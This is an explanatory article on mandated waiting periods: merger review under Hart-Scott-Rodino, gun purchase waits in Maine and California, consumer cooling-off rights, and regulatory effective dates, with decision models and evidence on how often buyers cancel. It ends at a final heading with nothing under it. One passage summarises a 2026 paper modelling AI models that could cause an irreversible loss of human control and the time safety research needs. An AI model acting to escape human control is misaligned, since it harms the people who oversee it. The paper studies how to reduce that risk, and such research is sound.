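# Mandated waiting periods before consequential decisions take effect

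## What is a mandated waiting period?

A mandated waiting period is a minimum time that a rule sets between a decision and when it takes effect or becomes final. Governments impose them on company mergers, gun purchases, door-to-door sales and their own regulations. Most last between three days and two months.

Mergers are the fullest example of the mechanism. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the federal law on merger notification in the United States, requires two large companies that sign a merger agreement to file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and then wait 30 days before closing the deal. According to the FTC's guide to the process, one of the two agencies takes the case and reads the filings. If it ends the wait early or lets it run out, the companies can close. It may instead send a "second request", a demand for business documents and market data,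 which stops the deal until both companies have substantially complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed. By then the agency has to settle with the companies on conditions, ask a federal court to stop them, or let the deal through. The companies can close if no court orders them not to.

Lantheus and Curium, two suppliers of radioactive drugs for medical imaging, each received a second request on 21 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FTC Extends Antitrust Review of Planned Lantheus-Curium Merger* (2026). They aim to close their merger in the first half of 2027, but the timing now depends partly on how fast they can produce the requested documents.

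### The six parts of a waiting rule

Any rule that mandates a waiting period has to specify what starts the period, how long it lasts, who may act during it, what they may do, what happens if nobody acts, and which cases are exempt.

Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 18a*, the 30-day waiting period for a merger begins when the agencies receive the filings from both sides, not when the merger agreement is signed, so the agencies have something to review from the start. Similarly, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2022), gives someone who buys goods online 14 days to withdraw, counted from the day the goods arrive, or the day the last parcel arrives if the order comes in several. If the seller never mentions the right of withdrawal, the buyer gets another 12 months. Maine's gun law uses a cruder rule. As the U.S. Court of Appeals for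 the First Circuit's *Beckwith v. Frey* (2026) sets out, its 72 hours run from the agreement between buyer and seller, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the sale.

Waiting periods are counted in different ways. California's ten-day wait for a gun is ten 24-hour periods, counted from the date and time at which the California Department of Justice accepts the electronic record of the sale, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The US rule on doorstep sales gives the buyer until midnight of the third business day. Saturday counts as a business day but Sunday does not, so a buyer who signs on a Friday normally has until the end of Tuesday, according to the FTC's worked examples. An ordinary American regulation takes effect at least 30 days after publication, and a major one after at least 60 days under the Congressional Review Act (reprinted in the U.S. Government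 Publishing Office's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, 2016), though an agency can always choose a later date. Major regulations include those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

The reviewer is whoever can use the wait to stop or change the decision. In a merger, that is an agency, with a court behind it. For a major regulation, it is Congress. In a consumer sale, it is the buyer, who also made the decision. The 30-day minimum for ordinary regulations has no appointed reviewer. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the agency to publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but the clause names nobody who can block it during that time. People may petition the agency to repeal a rule, but that right isn't limited to the 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and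 Comment Rulemaking*, courts have read the purpose of the wait as giving those affected a reasonable time to adjust to the rule.

Reviewers' powers also vary widely. A European consumer can end a contract with one clear statement and doesn't have to give a reason. Congress has to pass a joint resolution of disapproval through both houses, and the president can veto it. If the resolution becomes law, the agency may not issue substantially the same regulation again unless a new law authorises it. The antitrust agencies can lengthen the wait themselves by asking for documents, but they need a judge to stop a deal.

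A waiting period also has a default, which is what happens if nobody acts before it ends. Mergers may close, regulations take effect and purchases stand, so a buyer who has second thoughts about a new roof has to send a letter to cancel. A legislature could instead make a decision lapse unless somebody confirms it. Gun laws partly do this, because the buyer has to return to the shop to collect the gun and can drop the purchase by staying at home. Nancy Coshow, one of the people who sued over Maine's law, complained of having to drive eighty miles twice within three days, once to buy a handgun and once to collect it. In California, a buyer who has not collected the gun within 30 days of the dealer's submitting the record loses the sale and has to start again with a new record and new fees.

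The end of a waiting period does not mean that the decision has been cleared, either. Under the merger statute, an agency's failure to act does not bar later proceedings against the same deal. Under the Congressional Review Act, courts and agencies may not infer any intent from Congress's inaction.

Some exceptions to waiting periods are for urgency. The good-cause exception lets a US agency skip or shorten a wait that it finds impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, and the president can put a major regulation into force immediately to meet an imminent threat to health or safety. Under the FTC's doorstep-sales rule, *16 CFR Part 429*, a buyer who called the seller in to deal with an emergency can give up the right to cancel, but only in a signed statement in the buyer's own handwriting that describes the emergency. Other exceptions are for small transactions, such as sales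 covered by the doorstep rule that are under $25 at home or $130 elsewhere, and mergers below a size threshold, which the statute sets at $50 million and adjusts as the economy grows. There are also exceptions for people the legislature trusts, such as police officers buying guns.

### Suspensive waits and cancellation windows

Waiting periods differ in whether the decision takes effect before the period ends. In a suspensive wait, it does not, so companies cannot complete a merger and a shop cannot hand over a gun until the wait is over. In a cancellation window, the decision takes effect immediately but can be undone without penalty until the period ends, as when a buyer receives goods and can still return them.

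Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, argues that the right form depends on what the wait is for. An online shopper needs to see the goods, and the seller has to send them only if the contract is already binding, so the contract must take effect immediately. But someone who signed under pressure from a salesman at home would not be fully protected if the salesman could demand payment during the cooling-off period. Mankowski says it is better for such a contract to have no effect until the period ends. EU legislators mostly chose otherwise. Under the directive, member states may not stop the parties from performing the contract during the 14 days, but states may keep existing national laws that bar doorstep traders from collecting payment in that time.

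The American doorstep rule is also a cancellation window, but it includes a short suspensive wait. The buyer can pay on the day of the sale, and the seller has ten business days to refund the money after a cancellation. But the seller may not transfer the buyer's debt to a finance company until midnight of the fifth business day after the sale, presumably because a debt is much harder to cancel once a third party holds it.

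A suspensive wait delays everybody, including people whose decisions were sound, while a cancellation window mostly troubles those who use it and the sellers who have to take things back. On that score the window looks like the better instrument, but it works only where somebody can undo the decision. That explains much of what EU law exempts, including food that spoils quickly and, in examples from ECC-Net's *Cooling-Off Period*, a tailor-made suit or an unsealed DVD. It also explains why gun laws use the suspensive form. Maine's legislators wanted to reduce suicides and homicides after impulsive purchases, and a right to return the gun within three days would prevent neither.

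Major regulations are subject to both a waiting period and possible reversal afterward. They cannot take effect for 60 days, and Congress can also disapprove a regulation that is already in force, in which case the law treats it as though it had never taken effect.

### Approvals, injunctions and moratoriums

Three other legal devices also hold decisions up, and people easily confuse them with waiting periods.

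Unlike a waiting period, an approval requirement blocks an action until somebody approves it. The merger statute treats the two separately, exempting certain bank deals that already need a regulator's approval under banking law. The difference matters most when the reviewer is slow or short of staff, because a deal nobody has examined can go ahead after a waiting period but not under an approval requirement. Some laws combine the two. California checks a gun buyer's eligibility during the ten days, and if the department places the sale on delay, the dealer must keep the gun until the department lifts the delay.

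A court injunction is an order in a particular case, and someone has to request it and argue for it. For example, gun dealers and others asked a federal district court to stop Maine from enforcing its 72-hour wait. The court agreed in February 2025, after finding that they would probably win, that they were suffering irreparable injury, and that fairness and the public interest favored them. The First Circuit lifted the injunction in April 2026 because it thought the law likely constitutional. In October the US Supreme Court declined to take the case (Andrews, 2026, *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to Maine's 72-hour waiting period*), although federal appeals courts remain split over such laws (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review*).

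A waiting period applies to every buyer the law does not exempt, without requiring proof of anything about the buyer. The district court counted this against Maine's 72-hour wait. The state had compared the wait with background checks and with old restrictions on gun use by drunk people, but the court replied that those laws depend on facts about the individual and the wait does not.

A moratorium comes earlier than any of these, because it temporarily stops people from making a whole class of decisions, good and bad. A reviewer therefore has no finished decision to examine. Some US presidents have opened their terms with a moratorium on new regulations to get control of what the agencies were producing. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies have often carried out these freezes under the good-cause exception, even though that exception exists to let them move faster.

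### Seven waits compared

| Decision | Length of wait | Clock starts | Form | If nobody acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation | At least 30 days | Publication | Suspensive | Takes effect | National Archives |
| Major US regulation | At least 60 days | Publication or Congress's receipt of the agency's report, whichever is later | Suspensive | Takes effect | U.S. Government Publishing Office |
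| Large US merger | 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer), longer after a second request | Agencies' receipt of the filings | Suspensive | Companies may close | OpenJurist |
| EU online or doorstep purchase | 14 days (30 in some states after an unsolicited home visit) | Delivery of goods, or signing of a service contract | Cancellation window | Contract stands | EUR-Lex |
| US doorstep sale | Until midnight of the third business day | Date of sale | Cancellation window | Sale stands | FTC |
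| Gun purchase, California | Ten 24-hour periods | State's acceptance of the sale record | Suspensive | Buyer may collect; sale lapses if the gun is uncollected after 30 days | California Department of Justice |
| Gun purchase, Maine | 72 hours | Agreement to buy | Suspensive | Seller may deliver | First Circuit |

The end of the waiting period does not itself block anything under any of the seven laws. If the agency finds nothing in the filings, the buyer does not change their mind, or the firms under a new regulation make no preparations, the wait has only delayed the date on which the decision takes effect. Counts of how often a wait applies are also of little help in judging its effect. Companies reported 260 transactions under the merger law in November 2026, according to preliminary FTC data in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026),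 but that figure does not show how many of those deals will end differently because they had to wait. The evidence on each law needs to show what happens during the wait that would not have happened without it.

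## How can a delay prevent a harm instead of postponing it?

A delay can improve an outcome in four ways. The person making the decision may calm down and reconsider. New information may arrive. Someone else with the power to stop the decision may notice the problem. Or the people it would hurt may prepare for it or avoid it. If none of these happens before the waiting period ends, the delay only postpones the harm.

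Most waiting rules work mainly in one of the four ways. Doorstep-sales rules give the buyer time to reconsider, merger law gives antitrust agencies time to review the deal, and the 30 days before a US regulation takes effect give the firms it covers time to prepare. A wait that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Three days may be enough for a buyer to calm down but are little use to an agency that has to read a merging company's files.

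### The decider's impulse fades

Some of the clearest evidence that a short delay can change a decision comes from the ultimatum game, a laboratory game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money, quite possibly out of anger. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. These players accepted 60–80% of low offers, compared with less than 20% among players who didn't wait.

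A longer wait doesn't always work, though. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with a 24-hour wait. Some people played for cash, and others played for lottery tickets with several large prizes, to imitate high stakes. The wait reduced rejections among the lottery players, but the cash players rejected offers more often to begin with and still did a day later. Perhaps the sums were too small to be worth rethinking, or perhaps many of these players had a settled view that the offer was unfair, which a delay can't do much to change.

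Neither experiment shows that the later decision was better. A player who accepts a low offer earns more money than one who rejects it, but doesn't punish the other player for making it. A legislature that imposes a wait for this reason assumes that people make better decisions when they are calmer, which is easier to justify for suicide than for divorce.

When the wait starts also matters. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) had people wait between learning about their options and choosing. In several experiments, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, this wait made people substantially less short-sighted. Neither ordinary discounting of the future nor a bias toward the present could account for the results, which suggests that the time spent thinking was partly responsible. If so, a wait should start once people know what they are choosing,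 as the EU's does for online purchases, where it runs from delivery.

This route works only if the impulse fades before the wait ends, the person can still drop the decision at that point, and no quick substitute is at hand. A later impulse must also be unable to cause the same harm. For example, someone who waits three days for a gun may then own it for decades, and no wait applies in the next crisis. Studies of gun purchases and divorces test how often these conditions hold outside the laboratory.

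### New information arrives

Economists worked out the value of waiting for information in two papers about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities whose harm to the environment is uncertain, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that an irreversible choice has a hidden downside, because it gives up the chance to use what people learn later. Quasi-option value is the value of putting off an irreversible choice because information that could change it may arrive. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea applies outside environmental economics.

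The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example, and so does this section, with invented numbers. A government can clear the forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide again in the next period. Farming is worth 60 in each period. The standing forest is worth 10 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 200 if one of its plants yields a medicine, which has a probability of 0.4, and nothing otherwise. Botanists will know by the second period whether one of the plants does.

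Clearing the forest now is worth 60 + 60 = 120. Preserving it forever is worth 10 + 0.4 × 200 = 90 on average. Clearing is the better choice in a conventional cost-benefit analysis, which compares these two figures. But the government can also wait for the botanists. If they find a medicine, it keeps the forest and gets 200. If they don't, it clears the forest and gets 60. Waiting is worth 10 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 126 on average, more than either alternative.

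The government in this calculation is "risk-neutral", meaning it cares only about the average result. Waiting is still the better choice because the government can clear the forest later but can't restore it once it's cleared. Henry's general result is that even risk-neutral decision-makers choose irreversible actions too often when they replace uncertain values with their averages.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in general form. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, 0 for preserving and 1 for developing, θ for the unknown fact, and E for an average over what θ might be. If the decision-maker preserves now and will know θ before choosing again, the expected benefit is

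B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

If the decision-maker preserves now but has to make the second choice on today's averages, it is

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The quasi-option value is the first figure minus the second. For the forest, it is 126 − 90 = 36. The value can't be negative, because choosing the better option in each case does at least as well on average as choosing one option for every case.

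The quasi-option value is zero if no information can arrive, or if the information that arrives can't change the choice. Without botanists, the government would know no more after the first period than it did at the start, and waiting would be worth 90, compared with 120 for clearing immediately. Now suppose there are botanists, but the forest would be worth 70 in the second period even without a medicine. That is more than farming would bring in, so the government would keep the forest whatever the botanists reported.

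Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If farming were worth 80 in the first period instead of 60, clearing the forest now would be worth 140, and the government should do it even though it is irreversible. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the rule to companies, which should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information they would gain.

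All this assumes that the information arrives while the decision is on hold, but sometimes it doesn't. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In such cases the possibility of learning is a reason to do some of the development. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are of this kind, but they stress that somebody has to do and pay for the research, so a waiting period alone doesn't produce the information.

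In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model new technologies for which some dangers show up only with time and others only with wider use. The regulator in their model doesn't know how much the company developing the technology has learned, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case results from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how fast the technology can grow that changes as information arrives. A fixed waiting period is cruder because it ends on its set date even if nobody has learned anything. The second request in merger law is closer to an adaptive limit, because the agency can extend the wait when it has questions about the first filings.

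Few studies have measured quasi-option value, and the results the OECD describes differ a lot. Bulte and colleagues (2002) estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica. It justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for committing to the cleanup now instead of waiting a year to learn more, and that this compensation was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, so I would be careful with the figure.

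### Somebody else notices and can stop it

Calming down and learning more help only if the decision-maker wants a good outcome. A company that would profit from a harmful merger won't drop the deal after thinking it over. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that timing rules can reduce "agency problems", in which people who decide on behalf of others pursue their own interests. A waiting period can do this by giving an outsider the chance to step in.

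A delay is worthwhile if reviewers use it to prevent more harm than the waiting causes. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of being good, with a gain of 20, and a 0.1 probability of being bad, with a loss of 100. Acting immediately has an average value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Now suppose a rule delays every such action, which reduces its value by 2, and a reviewer uses the time to stop 60% of the bad actions and none of the good ones. A stopped action otherwise brings neither gain nor loss. The average loss from bad actions falls from 10 to 4, so the average value rises to 18 − 4 − 2 = 12.

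| | Gain from good actions | Loss from bad actions | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 18 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, reviewer stops 60% of bad actions | 18 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Wait, reviewer stops 20% of bad actions | 18 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Wait, nobody watching | 18 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

To get the general condition, let *p* be the chance that the action is bad, *s* the chance that the reviewer stops a bad action, *G* the gain, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of waiting. Acting now is worth

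(1 − p)G − pL,

and waiting is worth

(1 − p)G − p(1 − s)L − c.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves psL − c. The wait pays when

**p × s × L > c**,

that is, when the chance of a bad action, times the chance that the reviewer stops it, times the loss, exceeds the cost of waiting. The gain from good actions drops out, because they go ahead either way. In the example, the reviewer has to stop at least 2 ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 20% of bad actions for the wait to break even. With nobody watching, the bad actions do the same damage later and the wait loses 2.

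Under this condition, some waits can't be justified however good the reviewer is. If only one action in a hundred were bad, the average loss would be 1, and even a reviewer who caught every bad action would save less than the wait's burden of 2. This is a good argument for exempting small or routine decisions. The burden has to include everything the wait does to people whose actions were fine, including any harm the delay causes them.

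The example optimistically assumes that reviewers never stop a good action. If they stopped a share *f* of the good ones, the wait would lose a further 18 × *f*. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait would do more harm than good once *f* passed about 22%. A reviewer who blocks everything catches every bad action, but leaves everyone worse off than if there had been no wait.

The 60% is the product of the chances that the reviewer notices the action is bad, has the authority to stop it, and is willing to use that authority. For instance, a reviewer who notices 75% of bad actions, always has authority over them, and acts on 80% of those noticed will stop 0.75 × 1 × 0.8 = 60%. If any of the three chances is zero, the wait only postpones the harm. A trade association may spot a serious mistake in an ordinary US regulation on the first day of its 30-day wait, but that wait has no reviewer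 with the authority to block the regulation.

Because the three chances multiply, a reviewer who is fairly good at each stage can still be poor overall. A 60% chance at every stage means stopping only about 22% of bad actions, barely above break-even. The benefit of an improvement also depends on which stage it affects. A reviewer who notices 90% of bad actions, has authority over 90% of those, and is willing to act on only 10% of the cases within that authority stops about 8% of bad actions. Monitoring that caught every bad action would raise that only to 9%, while doubling the willingness to act would raise it to 16%. Reviewers with more cases than they can read notice too few bad actions, so extra staff might help them more than extra powers.

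### Those affected prepare or move out of the way

A wait can also help when the harmful decision goes ahead on schedule, if people use the time to reduce the damage. If preparation cut the loss in the worked example from 100 to 40, the wait would again be worth 12.

A delay can prevent harm by giving people time to prepare, but only if they know what is coming and when, can do something useful about it, and have the means and enough time to finish. They also have to believe that the decision will take effect. A company that expects a new regulation to be withdrawn before then has little reason to buy the equipment the regulation requires.

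Courts sometimes allow time to adjust by leaving a law in force for a while after finding it unconstitutional. Niblett (2017), in *Delaying declarations of constitutional invalidity*, argues that this delay can greatly reduce transition costs and prevent wasted investments. But people may lose constitutional rights in the meantime. Niblett also expects governments to take less care to write constitutional laws if they know they will get time to repair bad ones, and courts to become less likely to uphold laws. If so, part of the benefit is lost before any delay begins.

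The value of a delay depends on how quickly people can use the time to put protections in place. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares gradual with instantaneous adoption of AI in a model where the capacity to adjust is limited. In the model, some slower speed is better than instantaneous adoption if the gain from the technology is below a threshold, but no slower speed is better if the gain is above it. The threshold depends on how much adjustment cost the slower speed saves per unit of benefit it gives up.

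Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies a more extreme case, a company whose AI models could cause an irreversible loss of human control. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk from the final model would be about 57 times the permitted maximum if nobody did any safety research, so research has to halve the risk almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months. The rules allow 30 months in total, including a year of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need more than 34 months and miss the deadline even with the delay. Nobody has measured the real productivity of safety research in these terms, and the scenario rests on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. But the same problem is common elsewhere.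 A town that needs three years to build a flood wall gets little protection from one year's notice, unless people can use the year to move.

### Does postponement alone have value?

One could object that a harm is better next year than this year, even if nobody changes their mind, learns anything, steps in or prepares. People usually give three reasons: future losses count for less, there is more time to prepare, and the threat may pass. Only the first applies when a delay does nothing but postpone the harm.

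Postponing a harm by a typical waiting period reduces its present value very little. At 5% a year, putting off a loss of 100 by 30 days reduces its present value by about 0.40. In the worked example, that loss has a one-in-ten chance of happening, so the saving is about 0.04. The same delay also postpones the gains from good actions, which loses about 0.07. The net effect of discounting is therefore slightly negative, even before subtracting the wait's cost of 2. Discounting favors delay only for actions that do more harm than good on average, and the right policy for those is to prohibit them.

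Postponing a harm is worth more when people value the added time itself, as they do when the harm is death. Someone who dies a year later has lived another year, and researchers would be wrong to count that as no benefit. But if a three-day wait only postpones a death by three days, the benefit is three more days of life.

Time to prepare helps only if somebody uses it, and the improvement then comes from the preparation rather than the delay. Similarly, a wait can help if the threat happens to pass in the meantime. If a fifth of bad actions became harmless during the wait for unrelated reasons, the wait in the worked example would break even. But opportunities pass too. If a fifth of all actions lapsed, good and bad alike, the wait would save 2 in losses but give up 3.6 in gains, on top of its cost. Delay helps in this way only if bad actions are considerably more likely to lapse than good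 ones.

Economists have formally separated the value of postponing a decision from the value of what is learned in the meantime. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, discusses a measure from Mensink and Requate (2005) called the "pure postponement value". It is the value of being able to act only in the second period, without learning anything in between, minus the value of acting now. For the forest it is 90 − 120 = −30, but the botanists' information adds 36, so waiting is better by 6. The measure can also be positive, if later is a better time to act. For example, a road that hardly anyone would use for its first ten years is better built in ten years' time.

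Postponement can even add to the harm. The OECD notes that putting off decisions on climate change while the science improves lets warming continue. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a powerful AI model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each advance to a more powerful one. Slowing development without doing more safety research leaves the danger of each advance unchanged and adds months of danger from operating existing models.

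### Telling prevention from displacement

Displacement occurs when a wait moves harm to a later date, another place or another method instead of preventing it. A study that counts harm only during the wait can't detect displacement. If nobody can collect a gun for three days, nobody will shoot themselves with that gun during that time, even if every death that would have happened then happens on the fourth day instead.

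Researchers can tell whether a wait prevents harm or only postpones it by counting the total harm well past the end of the wait and comparing it with the total among similar people who did not have to wait. For example, they could follow two groups of buyers, only one of which had to wait, and add up the deaths in each over several years. The waiting group's total would start out lower in either case, but it would catch up if the wait only postponed deaths and stay lower if the wait prevented them.

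Researchers often have only yearly totals for a whole state, but these can still help distinguish prevention from postponement. A permanent three-day wait that delayed every death by three days would reduce deaths in its first year by at most 3 in 365, or about 0.8%, and would change nothing in later years. Three-day postponements therefore can't explain a larger fall that lasts for years. The wait could still have postponed deaths for longer, if people who survive one crisis die in another two years later, so researchers have to keep counting long enough to include those deaths.

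People may respond to a delay by switching to another method or another place, and a study has to check for each. A study of a gun law should count suicides by every method. If gun suicides fall by 10 and other suicides rise by 4, the law has prevented 6. The study should also count people by where they live, because a buyer may drive to a state without a waiting period. Similarly, if a homeowner cancels a contract for an overpriced roof within three days and signs a similar one with another salesman a month later, the first company's records show only the cancellation, so the cooling-off rule looks like a success.

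Partial substitution only lowers the chance that the reviewer's intervention does any good. If a third of the bad actions stopped in the worked example came back in another form and did the same damage, the effective share stopped would be 40% instead of 60%. The wait would be worth 10 instead of 12, which is still better than acting now.

Broader counts also vary more by chance, so a fall of 30 that stands out among 100 gun suicides may be undetectable among 1,000 deaths of all kinds. A study that finds fewer gun suicides but no statistically significant change in total suicides has therefore not shown that people switched methods. Researchers can look directly for a rise in suicides by other methods and report how large a rise their data could have missed.

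## Do consumers use the right to change their minds?

Most consumers don't use it. When researchers ask sellers how many buyers cancel during a cooling-off period, sellers usually say none, or one or two in a hundred. Buyers may be content with their purchases, or sellers may behave better because they know buyers can cancel. But some buyers want to cancel and never get round to it, and the best evidence suggests that this is common.

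### Two reasons to let buyers cancel

The US rule on sales away from the seller's premises, in force since 1974, is mostly a response to pressure selling. At the FTC hearings before its adoption, a legal aid director from Peoria, Illinois, described salesmen who got into people's homes by offering a $5 check and then sold them a vacuum cleaner (quoted in Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Unlike a customer in a shop, who can walk out, a customer at home has to make the salesman leave, which many people find rude. Supporters expected buyers to reconsider once the salesman had gone, perhaps check prices elsewhere, and cancel if the purchase was a mistake.

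The EU's 14-day right also covers doorstep sales, but online it mainly helps buyers who haven't seen the goods. According to ECC-Net, the buyer has to tell the trader that they are cancelling, not just send the goods back, and then has 14 days to return them. The buyer often pays the return postage, but only if the trader warned them about it. The trader has 14 days to refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that the buyer has sent them.

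The American three-day cancellation period starts at the sale, so it is little help to a buyer who discovers a defect later. Sovern describes a 1981 survey for the FTC in which 82% of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed. Sellers have a good reason to delay delivery until the buyer can no longer cancel.

Lawmakers came close to requiring a suspensive wait, which delays the commitment itself, instead of a right to cancel. In 1968 the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of a loan secured on someone's home three days before signing. Negotiators from the two houses changed this to a right to cancel within three days after signing, and gave no reason in their report. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, drafted a model law under which a doorstep buyer owed nothing without confirming the purchase in writing, but the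 FTC chose a right to cancel.

A cancellation window is easier to defend politically than a wait before the transaction takes effect. In 1974, Congress passed the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA), which made home buyers wait at least twelve days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Angry buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the law.

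### What sellers and buyers report

Sovern, a law professor, surveyed sellers about how often buyers cancelled. In 2010 his assistants called 1,875 businesses, nearly all of them home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among these sellers, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, 29% said fewer than 1% did, and 8% said between 1% and 2% did. Only two reported that a fifth or more of their buyers cancelled.

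Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them about the right aloud. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". But sellers chose whether to bring it up, so those who did may differ in other ways too.

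Sovern also found that sellers who told buyers about their right to cancel were more than twice as likely to report a cancellation rate above 1% (43% compared with 20%). This comparison is less reliable because eleven of the sellers who told buyers gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%. If they meant less than 1%, the 43% falls to about 33%.

More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the right had cost them nothing or very little. The industry had expected much worse. In the 1960s, Amway's general counsel told a Senate subcommittee that a proposed cooling-off law would bring "a total destruction of our industry". When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, it got six. The only merchant to object sold fresh fish, which would be several weeks old before the company could collect it from buyers who cancelled. The low cost isn't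 clearly good news, though, since it may only mean that buyers hardly ever use the right.

The survey has other limits. Nine in ten businesses didn't take part, and those that did may be more conscientious than the rest. Sovern couldn't survey pure door-to-door sellers, the original target of these laws, because so few remain.

There is also an innocent explanation for low rates among contractors. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) points out that people who want to withdraw from a building project usually do so in the long run-up to signing, before the cooling-off period starts. The same is true of people moving to a retirement village. Someone replacing a few windows probably decides faster, so this may explain only part of Sovern's result.

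The Victorian study, commissioned by the Australian state's consumer agency, also included 1,500 telephone interviews with consumers. About 8% had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years, and 91% thought such rights were an important safety net. The 8% is a share of people, not of contracts, so it doesn't contradict Sovern's lower rates. Someone who cancelled one of ten contracts counts the same as someone who cancelled all ten. Victoria's rights also covered more kinds of sale, including telemarketing, used cars and homes.

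The 1981 survey for the FTC reached more than 1,400 American consumers, and none reported using the rule to cancel. But only seven had been dissatisfied before their goods arrived. Most of the 28 buyers classed as less than very satisfied did nothing about it. Asked why, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, and 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. These percentages are weak evidence because they come from only a couple of dozen people.

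### Why people keep what they don't want

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a buyer might regret a purchase and keep it anyway. Status quo bias is the tendency to leave things as they are, and the endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once you own it. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Sovern cites, people were randomly given either a mug or a candy bar and could then swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, mugs would have been equally popular in both groups, but 89% of the people given a mug kept it and only 10% of those given a candy bar swapped it for a mug.

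People also underestimate how attached they will become. A buyer may sign because they can cancel later, then find that cancelling feels like a loss. It's less obvious that anyone grows attached to a roof the contractor hasn't started, although in another experiment, merely holding a restaurant coupon made people like the restaurant more. Even without attachment, status quo bias can keep a buyer in the contract, because the right to cancel expires if they put off sending the letter until the fourth day.

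Paul Harrison, a marketing academic at Deakin University in Australia, tested cooling-off rights with Josh Newton in an online survey of 759 people. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* and the Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016) describe the results. The centre, an advocacy group, commissioned the research. Some participants made a choice and could then get in touch to change it, as under a cooling-off right. None did. Others had to get in touch to confirm their choice, which would have given them the same alternative, and none of them did either. A third group got a message asking whether they wanted to opt in, and 30% of them switched to the alternative.

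The 30% figure suggests that many people who let a cooling-off period run out would prefer something else, but the question may have nudged some of them to switch. Nobody responded without a prompt, most likely because people filling in an online survey have little at stake. The Victorian interviews show that real buyers do sometimes cancel.

A fraud case provides much stronger evidence. Between 2000 and 2007, the telemarketing firm Suntasia charged hundreds of thousands of people an average of $239 each for essentially worthless subscriptions (Rea, 2017, *Study Shows Default Choices Matter, Especially for Poorer, Less Educated Individuals*). During a federal lawsuit, the court made the firm let subscribers choose whether to stay. Some subscriptions ended unless the customer asked to continue, while others continued unless the customer cancelled by phone or by mailing in a form.

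*Knowing when to Quit* (Letzler, Sandler and colleagues, 2017) compared customers whose subscriptions were cancelled by default with customers who had to act to cancel. In the first group, 99.8% of subscriptions ended. In the second, the figure was 63.4 percentage points lower, or about 36%. For an ordinary product, the 99.8% would be weak evidence that customers wanted to cancel, since inertia also stops people from asking to keep things they like. But these subscriptions were worthless, so nearly two-thirds of the customers who had to act made a costly mistake by doing nothing. Letzler and colleagues caution that these customers may not be typical, and people who have already fallen for one telemarketing fraud may well be less attentive than most. Even so, regulators can't assume that buyers who don't cancel are satisfied.

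### Can a right that few people use still work?

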